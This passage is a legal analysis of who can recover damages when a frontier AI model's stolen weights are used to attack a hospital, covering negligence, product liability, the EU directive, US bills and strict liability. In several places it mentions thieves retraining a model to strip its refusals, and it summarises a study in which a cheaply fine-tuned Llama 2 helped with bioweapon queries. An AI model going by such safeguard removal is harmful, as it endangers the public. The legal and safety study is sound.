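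Neither rule would be an obstacle for the families, whose relatives are dead, or the hospital, whose equipment is ruined. The rules matter to everyone else the stolen model endangers. Suppose the developer announces the theft, and a second hospital spends $2 million on better defences and is never attacked. The developer's carelessness led to that spending, which may well have saved lives, but under Oregon's reasoning the hospital could not recover the money. An injunction would not help it much either, because the hospital would struggle to show imminent danger before a theft, and an order to the developer could not bring back the copies afterwards.

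### Statutes written for someone else

Legislatures have given more rights to people whose data a company loses, but they have defined those people narrowly. Georgia's notification law, for example, requires companies to tell residents when someone has acquired their unencrypted personal information. A developer that lost only model weights would ordinarily not have to notify anyone under such a law, including hospitals the thief might later attack.

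Some statutes also let people recover a fixed sum without proving a loss. California's medical-privacy act allows $1,000 for each person whose records a health care provider negligently releases. In *J.M. v. Illuminate Education, Inc.* (2026), the California Supreme Court considered a student's claim against a company that served his school district, after hackers accessed his medical information through the company. On the facts he alleged, the company was not a "provider of health care," so he had no claim under the medical-privacy act. He had no claim under the state's customer-records act either, because the education office had bought the service and he was not the company's customer. The hospital's patients are even further from protection under these acts, because the developer never held any information about them.

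The common-law cases are more useful to the families. The Pennsylvania court's reasoning about risky storage does not depend on the stolen thing being personal data. The court also cited a comment in the Second Restatement about property that offers criminals a "peculiar temptation or opportunity", which fairly describes the weights of a model that is good at hacking. The UPMC employees, like the patients, were harmed by two crimes, a theft and a later misuse of what the thief had taken.

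The developer would answer that UPMC knew exactly whom it was endangering. UPMC had a list of 62,000 names and had demanded the information as a condition of employment. Criminals could use that information only against the people on the list, whereas a thief can use a model against anyone. A judge who accepted *Dittman* could therefore still refuse to extend it to the hospital's patients, although the general duty to strangers does not require a list of names.

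If the criminals also copied patient records, data-breach law would make the hospital's position worse, because the patients could bring an ordinary data-breach claim against the hospital for failing to keep the criminals out.

### Personal data inside the weights

Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training data, and researchers have prompted models to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. If the stolen weights contained such passages, the people described in them would have something closer to a data-breach claim. Their case would be strongest if the developer had trained the model on private conversations or medical notes, and weak if the passages came from public web pages.

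*J.M.* suggests how a court might treat the claim. The California judges held that medical information can lose its confidentiality even if no unauthorised person has looked at it, as long as the breach exposed it to a "significant risk of unauthorized access or use". They contrasted a thief who wants the data with one who takes a computer for the hardware. Someone who steals weights to get a hacking tool is more like the second, because they get the memorised phone numbers only by accident. The medical-privacy act also wouldn't cover most developers. In any case, a person whose phone number was in the weights would be suing over the loss of privacy, and that suit would provide no remedy for a patient who died because the hospital's computers stopped working.

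### Who can recover money alone

Even if the developer owed someone a duty of care, the law may not compensate that person's type of loss. In most American states, a person whose loss is purely economic cannot recover it in negligence without showing some further duty, such as one arising from a special relationship. Judges adopted this rule because financial losses spread easily. If a careless driver blocks a bridge, thousands of people may lose a day's earnings, and all those losses are foreseeable.

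Oregon applies the rule strictly. Hackers exploited a weakness in an Oregon medical practice's firewall and took information on at least 750,000 patients. According to the complaint, the practice waited about five months to tell them, and someone used one patient's debit account to make fraudulent purchases. In *Eldred v. Oregon Anesthesiology Group* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of that patient's negligence claims. He had lost money but suffered no injury to his body or property. Being a patient did not by itself create the special relationship he needed, and neither did the state and federal security laws he cited. The court thought it irrelevant that the patients were a limited group.

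*Dittman* also reached the opposite conclusion on this point. In Pennsylvania, a claimant can recover purely financial loss if the defendant broke a duty that exists independently of any contract, as UPMC's duty of care did. Two people who lose the same amount to the same kind of fraud can therefore get different results in Pittsburgh and Portland.

The rule does not affect the families' claims. A death is a bodily injury, so the financial losses it causes, such as funeral costs and the wages the patient would have earned, are not pure economic loss.

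The hospital can claim for the destroyed equipment, since repair costs for damaged property ordinarily fall outside the bar on pure economic loss, as the federal district court in Oregon observed in *Summit RWP, Inc. v. Tremco CPG Inc* (2025). In Oregon, the claimant need not own the property. A subcontractor was able to recover over badly welded pipes that belonged to someone else, because they were damaged while in its possession and control. If the attack burned out a scanner, the hospital could probably also recover the income the scanner would have earned. Recovery is harder to predict for computers that still work once their software is reinstalled, because courts disagree about whether erased or locked data counts as damaged property. If it does not, the cost of restoring the records, the overtime and any ransom may all be pure economic loss.

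English law draws a similar line, which can be a fine one. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a power cable that supplied a steelworks. The owner recovered for the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the lost profit on four more batches it could have melted during the power cut.

The suppliers, who lost only income, have the weakest claim. They could cite *Dittman*, but the court would have to extend it from people who had entrusted their data to UPMC to businesses that had never dealt with the developer.

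The banks that sued the grocery chain Schnuck Markets were closer to the position of a thief's later victims, because they were not the people in the data either. Hackers had stolen the details of about 2.4 million payment cards from the chain, and the banks had to issue new cards and refund fraudulent charges. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Inc.* (2018), the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit. According to CU Times (2018), the judges reasoned that the card networks' contracts already divided up such losses, even though the banks had no contract with Schnucks itself.

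That reasoning doesn't fully apply to the suppliers, because no chain of contracts links them to the developer. But they could have asked for minimum payments in their contracts with the hospital, or insured their income. In a decision under New Jersey law, the Fifth Circuit was more generous to plaintiffs and allowed banks to sue a company that had processed card payments. The test in New Jersey is whether the defendant could foresee losses to an identifiable group. The banks that issued the cards were such a group, but a developer can hardly identify the suppliers of a hospital that no criminal has yet chosen to attack.

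Ramakrishnan wants courts to compensate more of these losses by extending the developer's duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Breaking into a hospital's network is such a wrong, but his proposal fits a model that misbehaves on its own better than one that criminals direct. It also might not reach a supplier two steps away from the attack.

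### What regulators and settlements add

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has long treated poor data security as an unfair business practice. Its best-known case was against the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment details for more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no power over its cybersecurity, but a federal appeal court disagreed in 2015. Later that year Wyndham settled without paying a fine, agreeing to maintain a security programme and undergo annual audits for up to 20 years.

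The FTC's power over unfair practices could apply to model weights more easily than the data-breach statutes do. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. This definition does not mention personal data, so the FTC could argue that storing a dangerous model carelessly is an unfair practice. It could also act before anyone was hurt, which private claimants usually cannot do. Nobody appears to have tested the argument, and a developer would object that later victims such as hospital patients are not its consumers.

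An FTC case would help the families mainly as evidence. They cannot sue under the statute themselves, but years of FTC complaints and orders describe the access controls and monitoring that ordinary companies should have. Frontier weights are worth far more to criminals than the files in those cases, so a developer could hardly argue for doing less. Some states also give companies that follow a recognised security standard a defence to data-breach claims. These laws, too, depend on a court being able to assess whether security is reasonable.

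Data-breach settlements are a less encouraging example. UPMC agreed in 2021 to pay $2.65 million, or about $43 for each of the 62,000 employees. After a 2017 breach that affected about 147 million people, the credit-reporting company Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, or about $4 a person. Such settlements work because the company's own records identify the claimants, and most of their losses are small and similar. The hospital attack would produce a few very large claims from people who aren't in any such records, and each claimant would have to prove that the stolen model caused the death. As in the anthrax case, though, surviving a motion to dismiss may be enough to produce a settlement.

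### The leak of EternalBlue

The closest real event to a theft of dangerous weights involved a hacking tool called EternalBlue. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, is widely believed to have built it to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it online in spring 2017. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many organisations had not installed it.

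In May, criminals or spies used the tool in WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. It hit 48 hospitals and clinics of Britain's National Health Service, along with companies such as Renault and FedEx. The British government later estimated the health service's costs at £92 million, and Cyence, a cyber-risk modeling company, estimated the worldwide cost at about $4 billion.

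NotPetya followed in June and did more damage. It looked like ransomware, and about 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, according to *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in the legal database of CCDCOE, a NATO-linked research centre. The American and British governments blamed Russia the following February, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*. A list of losses on the magazine service Zinio gives $870 million for the drug company Merck, $400 million for FedEx and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk. It also gives a White House estimate of $10 billion for the total.

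None of these victims appears to have recovered anything from the NSA. The first obstacle is that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives consent for many negligence claims but excludes those that arise in a foreign country, which rules out claims by the British hospitals and for most of Maersk's losses. The Act also excludes claims about officials' policy choices. This discretionary function exception exists to stop judges from second-guessing decisions based on social, economic or political policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can Mass Shooting Victims Sue the United States?*. The NSA's decision to keep a software flaw secret so it could spy on foreign targets is very probably a policy choice of this kind.

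Careless storage is different, at least if the agency's staff broke a specific rule that left them no discretion. The Fourth Circuit accepted such an argument in 2019, the Congressional Research Service recounts, when it let victims of the 2015 Charleston church shooting sue the government for allegedly mishandling the gunman's background check. The government settled in 2021 for $88 million. The Charleston victims could find out how the check had gone wrong, but nearly every document a claimant might want from the NSA is probably classified, according to a lawyer interviewed by BenefitsPRO (2017). The lawyer also thought it would be hard to prove that the agency's negligence had caused any harm.

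Causation would be hard to prove even with the documents. CCDCOE describes EternalBlue only as "possibly" developed by the NSA. NotPetya first reached its victims through an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it could also spread without the leaked tool. The government would also blame victims who had not installed Microsoft's fix. That argument would be weaker against the hospital's patients, because no single update protects a network against every attack a capable model might make.

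A private developer has no sovereign immunity and cannot rely on the discretionary function exception, so a suit against one would avoid the largest obstacle for NotPetya's American victims. Even so, they might be unable to recover much of their loss. Merck and FedEx lost a great deal of business while their computers were down, and those lost sales would be pure economic loss unless a court treated the wiped machines as damaged property.

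## Whether a stolen model can be a defective product

The families of the dead patients would have an easier case if they did not have to prove that the developer was careless about security. Under product liability, the law on harm from defective products, someone hurt by an exploding bottle can often sue the bottler without proving carelessness. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts should apply this law to AI. Product liability protects strangers as well as customers. In the nineteenth century, a person generally needed a contract with the seller to sue over a defective product, but *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) ended that rule in New York, and other states followed. A pedestrian injured when a car's wheel collapses can now sue the carmaker, so it would not matter that the patients had never dealt with the developer.

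American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- Manufacturing defect: one item departs from its maker's own design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- Design defect: every item is unreasonably dangerous, even if the maker built it exactly as planned. Most courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits.
- Failure to warn: the maker did not tell users about a risk that was not obvious. Courts decide whether its warnings were reasonable.

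The thief's copy is identical to the original, so it has no manufacturing defect, and no warning label would have stopped the criminals. The families would have to argue that the design itself was defective. Weighing the design's risks against its benefits is close to the test for negligence, but the claim could still help the families because the defendant carries part of the burden of proof. Under a standard California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In negligence, the burden stays with the claimant.

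### Rulings on whether AI is a product

Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods and not to services, such as a doctor's or accountant's advice. An AI model fits neither category well. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first major American injury case about a chatbot built on such a model. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product, at least for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The ruling came early in the case, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed it.

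Other courts have disagreed about whether software in general is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeal court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a federal judge in California who treated certain features of social media platforms as products in 2023. A California state judge ruled in 2023 that such platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them continue.

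Sharkey argues that courts should allow a product claim when something exposes society to grave and widespread harm, whether or not it has a physical form. A frontier model that is good at hacking would easily meet that test. But the test only determines what counts as a product, and the families would also have to show that the developer had supplied the model to someone.

### The developer never sold the thief's copy

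Section 1 of the Restatement on product liability, published in 1998, applies to a business that "sells or distributes a defective product". A developer whose weights are stolen has neither sold nor distributed them. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that product liability would not cover any of his examples, whether the thief takes the weights from storage, in transit to a government agency, or from an outside tester. The victims would have to sue for negligence instead.

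The Restatement also covers businesses that give products away to promote their other commercial activity. Strangely, this means a developer that published its weights to attract customers might face a product claim, while one that meant to keep the same model secret but guarded it badly would not.

The families could ask a court to extend the law. California's courts have already applied strict product liability to businesses that rent or lend goods and, in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), to an online marketplace where another company sold a hoverboard that caught fire. The *Loomis* court considered whether the defendant could help make the product safer, whether it might be the only business the injured person could reach, and whether it could spread the cost of compensation. A developer whose weights were stolen fits all three fairly well, because it controls the security, the thief has vanished,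 and it can include the cost of thefts in its prices.

Ramakrishnan replies that the businesses in such cases were all part of a commercial chain of distribution. He also fears side effects. Product liability normally reaches everyone in that chain, so if courts stopped requiring a commercial motive, a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app, for example, could be liable for its defects. That example is less persuasive for theft, since a court could extend liability only to companies that sell AI. But judges would have little reason to take such a large step when negligence already covers careless storage.

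### A model already on sale as a service

If the developer had been selling access to the model for months before the theft, the families could argue that it had distributed the model and that the stolen copy had the same design as the one its customers used.

A car company could face a similar argument if a thief took an unsold car from its factory, the brakes failed, and the car hit a pedestrian. The company has sold thousands of cars with the same brakes, but it never sold that car, so on the ordinary reading of section 1 the pedestrian would probably have to sue in negligence. In a case about a stolen model, the victim's lawyer could answer that software is different, because the developer serves all its customers from a few copies of one file and the thief took an exact duplicate. No court appears to have decided the point.

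Even if a judge accepted that answer, the families would need to identify a defect in the design. The developer sold only a service that included classifiers and monitoring, and the thief took the weights without them. A jury might find the bare weights very dangerous but the service reasonably safe.

The families would also need to suggest a safer design, or at least answer the developer's evidence that there was none. One possibility is a model with less ability to hack, but legitimate users would lose a good deal, since they use the same ability to find flaws that software companies need to fix. Another is a model whose refusals survive retraining, but developers do not appear to have a reliable way to build one. The design claim is more promising if the dangerous ability was of little use to customers and the developer could have left it out cheaply.

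### Copies held by customers and cloud companies

Some customers receive the weights themselves. Ramakrishnan quotes a Vox report that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed security, took the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. If a developer supplied weights to a customer commercially and a thief stole them from that customer, the families could probably meet the requirement of a sale or distribution.

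If a cloud company only rents computers to the developer, it resembles a warehouse, and the developer has not distributed anything to it. If it offers the model to its own customers, it is more like a shop that stocks the developer's goods. The families might be able to sue the cloud company too in that case, because shops can be liable for defective products they sell.

The defect must normally have existed when the product left the developer. The families could argue that the developer should have supplied the weights in encrypted form, or with software that blocked large transfers. A failure-to-warn claim is also plausible here, because the customer might have protected the weights better if the developer had explained how. If the customer ignored good instructions, the families would do better to sue the customer.

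The developer would point out that criminals had retrained the model. Sharkey infers from *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) that an AI developer may be responsible for some dangers that other people introduce. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could have to warn about asbestos parts that others later added to its equipment. But the Court was applying maritime law to equipment that needed the added parts to work, and a model doesn't need its refusals removed to work. The ordinary argument that a reasonable developer expects thieves to remove a model's refusals would help the families more.

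### Cars that were too easy to steal

A plaintiff can allege that a product is defective because it is easy to steal. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States from the 2011 to 2022 model years without an immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting unless the right electronic key is present. Videos on social media later showed how to start these cars with a USB cable. By February 2023, the federal road-safety agency had linked thefts of these cars to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

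Owners sued the companies over the missing device, and the companies settled in 2023 for about $200 million. Cities including Seattle, Cleveland and New York sued over the public cost of the thefts, relying mainly on negligence and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort. In November 2023 federal judge James Selna let most of the cities' claims continue, even though third parties had committed the thefts. In December 2025 the companies also settled with 35 states and agreed to offer free metal sleeves to protect the ignitions of millions of cars, at a cost that Minnesota's attorney general estimated at more than $500 million. Because the owners and the states settled, neither dispute established that a manufacturer must compensate someone hit by a stolen car.

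The Hyundai and Kia litigation helps the families answer the claim that only the thief is ever responsible for a theft. It does not solve the problem of the missing sale, because the companies had sold all the cars. Their alleged mistake was also in the car itself, whereas the mistake in the hospital case was letting one employee copy the weights without a second person's approval. The weights were no easier to copy than any other file. The thefts from Avis's rental lot are a closer comparison, and Avis was sued for negligence.

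Ramakrishnan makes a related criticism of product liability for AI in general, which is that it directs jurors to a finished product's design when the complaint is often about a company's procedures. California's instruction on design defects, for example, tells jurors to consider the cost of an alternative design. That would confuse jurors who had to decide whether a developer should have watched its staff more closely. The comparison with immobilisers works best for weights that a developer sold to customers without built-in protection, since the protection would then have been part of the product.

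### The new European directive

Europe is about to adopt rules that are much better for claimants in some respects. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive, and member states must write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A model launched earlier stays under the old rules, even if someone steals it later, unless an update changes it enough to count as a new product.

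The claimant does not have to prove fault. Software, including AI systems, is expressly a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Mere information and source code are not products, so a developer might argue that a bare file of weights is only information. A court would probably reject this argument, because the weights determine what an AI system does when it runs.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A security vulnerability can be a defect, and courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements. They must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of damage suffered. The families would cite the AI Act's duty to protect the most capable models and their physical infrastructure. The developer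 would reply that this duty governs how a company guards its own copy, not how safe its product is for others.

The directive largely removes the developer's best defence under American law. Under article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage, and the recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity flaw. Compensation can be reduced if the injured person was at fault, but the patients were not responsible for the hospital's computers, so the developer could not reduce their damages by showing that the hospital had failed to install updates.

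Claimants also get help proving their case. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, and must presume a defect if it refuses. A court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. This second presumption helps most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It would help less if families had no evidence that the attackers used the stolen model, because they could not show that the causal link was even likely.

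Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, personal injury, medically certified psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for property they use exclusively for work. The families would therefore qualify, subject to national rules on which relatives can sue. The hospital and its suppliers would not qualify because they are organisations. The suppliers' claims would also fail because the directive does not compensate pure economic loss.

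### Weights stolen before and after release

A manufacturer has a complete defence under article 11 if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. According to the recitals, this includes cases where someone else made the product "leave the manufacturing process against their will", which almost exactly describes the theft of a model before release. A developer whose unreleased model was stolen would rely on both the article and the recitals.

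Internal use could weaken that defence. Putting a product into service means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and the definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. If the developer's staff in Dublin had been using the unreleased model to write commercial software, the families could argue that it was already in service. They could also rely on *Veedfald* (2001), a decision of the EU's Court of Justice under the old directive. A defective fluid from a Danish hospital pharmacy had ruined a donated kidney before a transplant. The court held that the fluid had been put into circulation, although it never left the public health service that made it. But the hospital had used the fluid to treat a patient, whereas the developer's staff would have used the model only for their own work. The argument from internal use would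 not apply to an American developer whose staff used the model only in California.

After release, the families' position is better but still uncertain. If the developer sells the model as an online service in Europe, that service is on the market, but the developer would argue that the stolen copy was not. The European Commission's *Blue Guide*, which explains EU product rules, supports this argument because it applies the concept of placing on the market to each individual item rather than to a type of product. The guide does not bind courts, however, and its approach suits physical goods such as kettles better than software that many people use from one file.

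A more promising argument is that the online service was the defective product, because its poor cybersecurity exposed the weights. The families would then not have to show that the developer had supplied the thief's copy to anyone. This argument fits an outsider who stole the weights through a flaw in the service. It fits the bribed employee less well, because a customer would not normally think of the developer's staff permissions as part of the product. The Court of Justice might take a broad view because the directive aims to protect people, but the examples in the recitals mostly concern products that become dangerous themselves, not products that someone copies and uses as a weapon.

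English law did not follow the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether software counts. The Act also gives a defence to a company that never supplied the product to anyone. Families suing in England would therefore be unlikely to succeed with a product claim over an unreleased model.

The hospital might have gained more from a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission published in 2022. It covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. Even with that presumption, the hospital would have had to show that the output came from the stolen model. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

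### Bills in the United States

American legislators could settle whether AI is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would create a federal product-liability claim for harm from AI systems. The bill treats AI systems as products and defines them to include almost any software that uses machine learning to make or assist decisions. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

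The bill does not address theft or unauthorised access. Its definition of design includes training, testing and fine-tuning, but not storage. The claims for defective products also depend on the product's condition at the time of "sale or distribution", so the families would face the same obstacle as under the Restatement. They could try the separate claim for careless design, whose opening words do not mention a sale. But a later provision requires anyone alleging a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative existed when the developer sold or distributed the product, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable.

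The bill would be more helpful to plaintiffs on alteration. A developer would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change does not count as one if the developer should reasonably have anticipated it. Removing a model's refusals is easy to anticipate. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, but its list of who can sue includes only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, not companies such as the hospital's suppliers.

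The bill has made little progress. According to the tracker PolicyRisk, three more senators joined as cosponsors in March 2026, but there have been no votes. BillTrack50 lists the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the last action. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Newer proposals respond mainly to AI agents that break into systems on their own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Hawley telling a September hearing that AI agents are "a product" and that their makers should pay if a recklessly made one crashes a hospital's emergency room. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents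 criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley had described a plan to hold companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Under that plan, a criminal group running a stolen model would be at least a reckless user, but the developer's poor storage would not obviously be reckless design.

Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The draft concerns harm caused by developers' agents, and a developer would deny that a stolen copy of its model was still its agent.

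The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a template state bill that would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The bill makes an exception where a third party has substantially altered the model. Unless a state defined that exception as narrowly as the AI LEAD Act does, the developer might escape a product liability claim if a thief had trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

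## Liability without fault for holding a dangerous model

A product claim would probably fail because the developer never sold the copy that the thief used. Another branch of tort law also lets claimants win without proving carelessness, and it doesn't require a sale. A company that carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, must pay for the resulting harm however careful it was. The Supreme Court of Alaska held two companies liable on this basis for the explosion at their explosives magazine outside Anchorage. If judges treated storing a dangerous model the same way, the families of the dead patients wouldn't have to prove that the developer's security was unreasonable. They would still have to prove that the criminals used the stolen model and that it made a difference.

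### The six factors

The doctrine goes back to the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), as Henson notes in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024). A Lancashire mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

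Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and poses a serious, foreseeable threat to people or property even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Many American courts still use section 520 of the Second Restatement, which lists six factors for the judge to weigh, no single one of which is required.

| Factor in section 520 | Applied to storing weights with serious hacking or biological-weapons ability |
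|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Contested, because no frontier developer has confirmed a theft and the probability is a guess |
| Harm likely to be great | Favours claimants if tests show that the model has the ability |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Contested, and depends heavily on who the thief is |
| Activity not in common usage | Favours claimants now, but less so as comparable open-weight models appear |
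| Activity unsuited to its location | Nearly irrelevant, because a thief can use a copy anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Contested, because the model may be very valuable even if careless storage is not |

The developer would cite *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) on reasonable care. Thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical had leaked from a rail car near Chicago, and the railway sued the shipper. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability. Careful handling could have prevented the leak, so he thought negligence law could deal with it.

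That reasoning weakens the hospital patients' case for strict liability. Their best negligence argument is that a cheap second approval would have stopped the bribed employee. If so, reasonable care could have prevented the theft, and a judge who followed Posner would see no need for strict liability. The factor helps claimants much more if a top intelligence service took the weights. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve the level of security meant to stop such a service, which is good evidence that care alone could not remove the risk.

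Common usage depends on how many people carry on the activity, not on how many benefit from it. A comment to section 520 says driving is common but storing high explosives is not, because relatively few people do it, even though construction depends on them. By the same reasoning, storing secret frontier weights is uncommon even if millions use the models. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more companies, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous abilities. Under the Third Restatement, that change could rule out strict liability on this ground, because an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous.

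Henson would drop common usage and location when applying the test to AI. Her main example, which does not involve theft, is a predictive tool for choosing which patients should get extra care. The tool favoured White patients over Black ones, and she argues that using it may be abnormally dangerous. She limits the proposal to certain uses of AI and to injuries to people, land or personal property, so it would not help the hospital's suppliers.

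### Whether theft is the danger that justifies the rule

Section 519 of the Second Restatement limits strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity to the kind of harm that makes the activity so dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), mother mink on a farm more than two miles away killed their young after blasting frightened them. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability because the law treats blasting as dangerous because of flying debris and violent shocks, not its effect on nervous animals.

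This limit can be an obstacle to a claim over stolen dynamite, since people worry about stored dynamite mainly because it may explode by accident. Weights on a disk hurt nobody until someone runs them, so the main danger of storing them is that someone will steal and misuse them. If a judge accepted that storing the weights was abnormally dangerous, an attack with a stolen copy would be the harm that justified liability without fault.

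The developer would therefore contest the first step by arguing that storage isn't dangerous in itself. The test in the Third Restatement is whether a serious risk remains when all actors take reasonable care, and a thief who attacks a hospital is plainly not taking care. Its comment on gun sales similarly attributes the danger to the improper use of guns rather than to their sale. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), an Oregon decision that requires the danger to be inherent in the activity. He also cites *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which the Supreme Court of North Carolina rejected automatic liability for possessing a lawful but dangerous object that someone else takes and uses for a crime.

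Advocates of strict liability often compare advanced AI to blasting or nuclear waste, as in Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. The comparison fits a model that malfunctions better than one that criminals steal, because debris and radiation can injure people without anyone committing a crime. The Anchorage case is closer, since thieves set off that explosion. But explosives can also go off by accident, so the case doesn't establish that a risk of crime alone justifies strict liability.

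A claimant who won on all these points could still lose on superseding cause. Section 522 of the Second Restatement preserves strict liability when a third person's unexpected conduct contributes to the harm, but it mentions only innocent, negligent or reckless conduct, not deliberate crime. The Alaska court accepted that a third person's crime could be a defence, though not on the facts before it.

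Under current law, most American judges would probably decline to apply strict liability to stored weights. A judge would be most likely to apply it in a state with a broad rule about explosives, if the developer had said the model was too dangerous to release.

### The act of a stranger in English law

English law has kept the rule in *Rylands* but gives the defendant a defence if a stranger caused the escape. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), someone had blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running, and the water damaged a tenant's goods below. On appeal from Australia, the Privy Council held that the occupier was not responsible for this malicious act. The defence fails if the defendant should have foreseen the stranger's act and guarded against it. In practice, this means courts must again ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, which strict liability was supposed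 to avoid.

If the families argued that the bribed employee was no stranger to the developer, an English court would probably be reluctant to agree. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published his colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge. That case concerned employers' liability for their employees' wrongs, not *Rylands*, but a theft for a private bribe is similarly remote from an employee's job. The criminal group that attacked the hospital had no connection with the developer.

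The families would lose even without the defence. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords treated the *Rylands* rule as protecting interests in land and ruled out claims for death or personal injury. The hospital occupies land, but it would have to persuade a court that a file "escapes" when someone copies it and leaves the original behind.

### What the reform proposals cover

Gabriel Weil has made the fullest case for strict liability for frontier AI. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing it with blasting or keeping a tiger, where those responsible must pay for injuries even if they took precautions. His earlier law review article, which he summarises in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, proposes strict liability for training and deploying systems whose properties are hard to predict or control. Courts or state legislatures could adopt the rule.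 Weil would also require more insurance coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. He would allow extra damages after smaller accidents, so that developers pay in advance for the risk of disasters too large to insure.

The argument about harmful behaviour that nobody can predict or prevent comes from Weil's 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes. In the attack on the hospital, however, the model did what the criminals wanted. If unpredictable behaviour is the reason for strict liability, section 519 would exclude such an attack. Weil's argument could be extended to theft, but it would need a different justification, such as the difficulty of keeping weights from a capable thief.

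*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) makes a proposal that expressly covers theft. In its experiment, 17 people played bioterrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They questioned Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 and a version that others had trained, for about $200, to stop refusing. The ordinary version refused most openly malicious requests, while the altered one usually tried to help. Nobody got everything they needed in the one to three hours available, though one person came close. The experiment had no group working without a model, so it is better evidence that refusals are cheap to remove than that the model made an attack more likely.

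Gopal and colleagues concluded that developers should be liable for catastrophes if they release a model's weights or fail to secure them, whoever causes the damage. The details matter for a theft:

- The proposal applies to theft by insiders and by outsiders, as well as to deliberate and accidental release.
- Deaths or economic losses must exceed a threshold set by lawmakers, perhaps a fraction of the toll of Covid-19.
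- The catastrophe must be foreseeable, with evidence that the risk was known.
- Developers must carry insurance, with severe criminal penalties for going without it, and lawmakers may cap the total liability.

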